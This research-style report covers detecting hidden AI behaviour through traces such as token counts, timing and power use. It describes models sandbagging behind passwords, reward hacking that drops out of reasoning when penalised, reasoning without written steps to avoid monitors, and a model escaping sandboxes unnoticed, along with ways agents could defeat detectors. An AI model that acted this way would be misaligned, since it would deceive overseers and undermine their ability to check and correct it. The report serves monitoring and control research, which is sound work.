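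Even under the strictest bound, the operator of a large facility could hide a good deal of computation. If the bound of 0.059 applied to each of 10,000 chips, the operator could hide as much work as 590 chips could do at full capacity. This is only an illustration, because the researchers have not extended the bound to several chips. Baker and colleagues think small-scale use of AI models could also go undetected because it could fall within the margin of error of sensors like these.

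## Testing the inference against an agent that adapts

A detector that works in a laboratory may fail on an agent that has a reason to change its trace. How much researchers can learn about this risk depends on which of three conditions they test.

An unaware agent has no instructions or training to hide anything and does not know about the trace. The model in the cube example copied its answer because copying earned a reward, and nobody had asked it to hide the copying. A concealing agent has been told or trained to lie, keep a secret or disguise its work, but the detector had no influence on this. In the third condition, the detector has shaped the behavior. For example, the agent's training may have penalized whatever the detector flagged, or the people who disguised the work may have known how the detector operates.

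The table sorts the results described so far. A dash means that none of these experiments tested the condition.

| Trace | Unaware | Concealing | Shaped by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | – | Concealed Information Test | People who learned how the test works |
| Knowledge inside a model | – | PIR, secret-keeping models, censored models | Model trained to evade PIR |
| Mentions in written reasoning | Hint experiments | – | – |
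| Response time and token counts | Timing and traffic experiments, honesty dilemmas | Models told to lie, providers that inflate counts | – |
| Effort | TRACE and similar methods | – | – |
| Actions | Goal recognition, role-play in the dungeon, text maps | – | – |
| Answers and stories | Role-play with a reason to lie but no instruction | Models told or trained to lie or keep a secret | – |
| Power use | Undisguised training | Disguised training | Disguises designed with knowledge of the detector |

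The last column has few entries, and most of them are discouraging. PIR did barely better than chance on the model trained to evade it, and the classifier that read chip counters failed to detect training more often when the people who designed the disguise knew an earlier version of the classifier.

The middle column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these agents hid an answer but not the trace. The models that Morales and colleagues told to lie had no incentive to shorten their reasoning. Only the experiments on power use and token billing involved deliberate changes to the trace.

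The bound on hidden computation and the rule for when an observer can exclude an action do not fit in the table because they are mathematical limits that cover every behavior their assumptions allow. An agent can escape them only by breaking an assumption. For example, the rule for excluding actions assumes that the agent always picks what it expects to work best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately chooses badly to mislead the observer.

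### How ordinary computing closes side channels

Programmers have been closing side channels for decades, and their defenses show how much extra work it takes to remove a trace. One defense is to make the running time independent of the secret. In Kocher's example, a program could do the extra multiplication at every step and discard the result when the digit of the key is 0. If half the digits are ones, a key of *n* digits then takes 2*n* operations instead of 1.5*n*, which is a third more. The program must also make every multiplication take as long as the slowest one. In general, a program whose running time reveals nothing must always take as long as its worst case.

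The other approach is to add randomness. Randomizing the calculation works better than adding random delays, which only force an attacker to take more measurements. The program mixes a fresh random number into the input, runs the calculation, and removes the number's effect at the end. The answer stays the same, but the attacker can no longer predict which steps will be slow. This takes some extra computation and a good source of random numbers.

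Worst-case timing would add a lot of overhead for a language model. If a service stretched DeepSeek-R1's shorter reasoning texts on mathematics problems to 10,000 tokens, the shortest fifth would become at least five times as long, and the longest texts would still stand out. A compromise with less overhead is to round every length up to one of a few sizes. With four sizes, the length of one reply can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

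Providers use defenses such as padding to protect customers from eavesdroppers, but padding also hides a response's true length from an outside overseer. The developer can still count the tokens before the padding is added.

An agent has less control over its timing and resource use than a programmer has over a program's. It usually cannot control the clock, the network or the meter on its hardware, though it does influence how much it writes and what it does. To make its token count uninformative, it would have to write roughly as much for easy questions as for hard ones, which would waste time on the easy ones or risk mistakes on the hard ones.

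### An audit with two opposing teams

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested detection methods against people trying to defeat them. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models were sandbaggers, trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that a sandbagger still had the ability it was hiding, the red team had to show that the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The three benign models could score no more than five points below the models they came from. But the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to see whether the blue team would mistake these habits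 for sandbagging.

The final game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal states. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but classified only two models correctly overall, so it must still have misclassified at least two of the benign models.

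These scores cannot establish an error rate. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get no more than one right 19% of the time. The blue team may therefore have been no worse than a coin, but its results give no reason to think it was better. The three kinds of method failed in different ways:

| Method | On sandbaggers | On benign models |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (reading answers, prompting) | Missed one | Odd habits looked suspicious |
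| Internal (linear probes) | Correctly indicated deception in one, across many tests | Odd habits caused false alarms |
| Training on a correct demonstration of the test | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes raised performance too |

The red team completely defeated the black-box methods. The same methods had mostly worked in an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, so the practice result alone would have made them look much more effective than they were.

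Linear probes, which score a model's internal numbers much as PIR does, did better. However, the blue team had trouble setting a cutoff and explaining what the probes had detected. It also couldn't tell whether to trust a probe or the black-box evidence when they disagreed.

Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the sandbaggers' full ability, whereas training on other tests or against refusals did not work. Some benign models also improved, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model had been hiding something. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging, which doesn't require knowing whether there was any.

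The red team designed its models to beat the blue team, so the game falls between ordinary concealment and behavior shaped by the detector. Real sandbaggers could be easier or harder to catch. A model that reasons about its strategy may reveal it in writing, which these models had no need to do, but it may also resist training that would restore a password-locked model's performance. The blue team did not rely on timing, token counts or power draw, so the game is only indirect evidence about them.

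### When training rewards evasion

In the auditing game, people worked out how to mislead the detector. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

Suppose breaking the rule gains the agent 1 point, the penalty is 10 points, and the monitor catches 5% of violations. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so training favors breaking the rule. If the monitor catches 20%, the expected penalty is 2 points, so training discourages breaking the rule. But the detection rate is not fixed, because training also favors the kinds of violation the monitor misses. Baum concludes that further training can make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor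 helps but does not remove the incentive.

Baum's argument does not establish how large the effect is in practice, but a mistake at Google provides some numbers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

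During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew by 26% too, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

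Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline in the other run. Even after that decline, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning was less reliable but still of some use.

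Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded may not protect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so pressure on the answer could also change the reasoning.

A developer can also shape a model by selection, even if nobody uses a detector's score as a training reward. Suppose a test catches 83% of concealing models, and the developer starts again whenever it flags one. If every new version conceals something and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%. The developer would then release a concealing model that had passed the test. This could happen with any of the detectors described above, including TRACE.

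### Traces that fade as models improve

Some traces grow weaker simply because better models can do more without leaving them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

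凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's study of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that works this way produces no reasoning tokens to count and no text for TRACE to cut short.

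In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models reason without written steps and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training, as measured by lower perplexity, were better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

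The link with perplexity is awkward for overseers because developers aim to lower perplexity in the first stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without written reasoning.

One of the architectural changes is looping, in which a model passes each token through the same layers several times before writing the next. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models on eight tasks. On most tasks, adding passes left the number of written tokens about the same, so a token count would not have revealed the extra computation. Extra passes should take more time and energy, which an overseer could measure. But if a model uses the same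 number of passes for every token, the time per token will not show which questions needed the extra passes.

Models' control over their written reasoning seems to be improving too. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described poor control as reassuring for safety. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

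Monitoring actions alone has also become less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

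Some models also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less reasoning after being told about a monitor. A token-count baseline from unmonitored runs would therefore be too high for monitored ones, and an overseer could mistake the drop for a sign of something else. Such suspicion may also make it harder for researchers to test newer models in the unaware condition.

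### Costly traces, combined traces and restricted messages

One argument for using indirect traces is that an agent cannot change all of them without some drawback. The best evidence is that disguising the power use of training slowed the training considerably. Long reasoning may offer similar protection. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehavior is difficult to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, and its finding about complicated escapes is consistent with this view.

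The protection depends on the model, however, because a task that requires written steps from a model with a 6-minute limit may not require them from one with a 40-minute limit. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also separates questions about the steps a model took from questions about why it gave an answer. Even when a model has to write out a calculation to get it right, it may not have to write down why it chose that calculation.

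Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that training removes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output, measured as mutual information. This stage involves no monitor, so it should not teach a model to evade one. The researchers tried it on three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method acts on written reasoning, so it is less clear how much it would help with a model that can do the work without writing.

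Combining several traces sounds safer than relying on one, but the benefit depends on how the overseer combines them. Take three independent tests, each with a hit rate of 0.83 and a false alarm rate of 0.04:

| Rule | Agents hiding something that it flags | Agents with nothing to hide that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any test does | 99.5% | 11.5% |
| Flag only if all three do | 57% | 0.006% |

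An adaptive agent may also weaken several tests with one change. Token count, response time and energy use all tend to rise with the amount of text, so an agent that writes less will lower all three. They are therefore closer to one trace than to three independent ones. Combining traces that depend on different things would be better, but the overseer still has to know which ones the agent has compromised. The same difficulty arose when people practiced a mental countermeasure.

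An overseer can also restrict what an agent sends. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) proved that even a perfect passive audit of an agent's messages can leave a full bit of private information undetermined. They also tested a filter on an agent that read incident reports and told a second agent which of 16 routes to send each one along. The filter replaced every message with a standard form of the chosen route. The second agent's decisions did not change, and the filtered messages could carry at most 0.028 bits about the private fact, even if the two agents shared a secret code.

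This limit is much stronger than any a detector provides, because it does not depend on recognizing suspicious behavior. It works well here because the second agent needs only one of 16 possible answers. An agent that writes software or research reports cannot do its job in a fixed format, and longer, freer messages leave more room for hidden content. A standard format also does not control when the agent sends a message. To close this timing channel too, the overseer would have to release messages on a fixed schedule and accept the delay, just as a constant-time program always takes as long as its slowest case.
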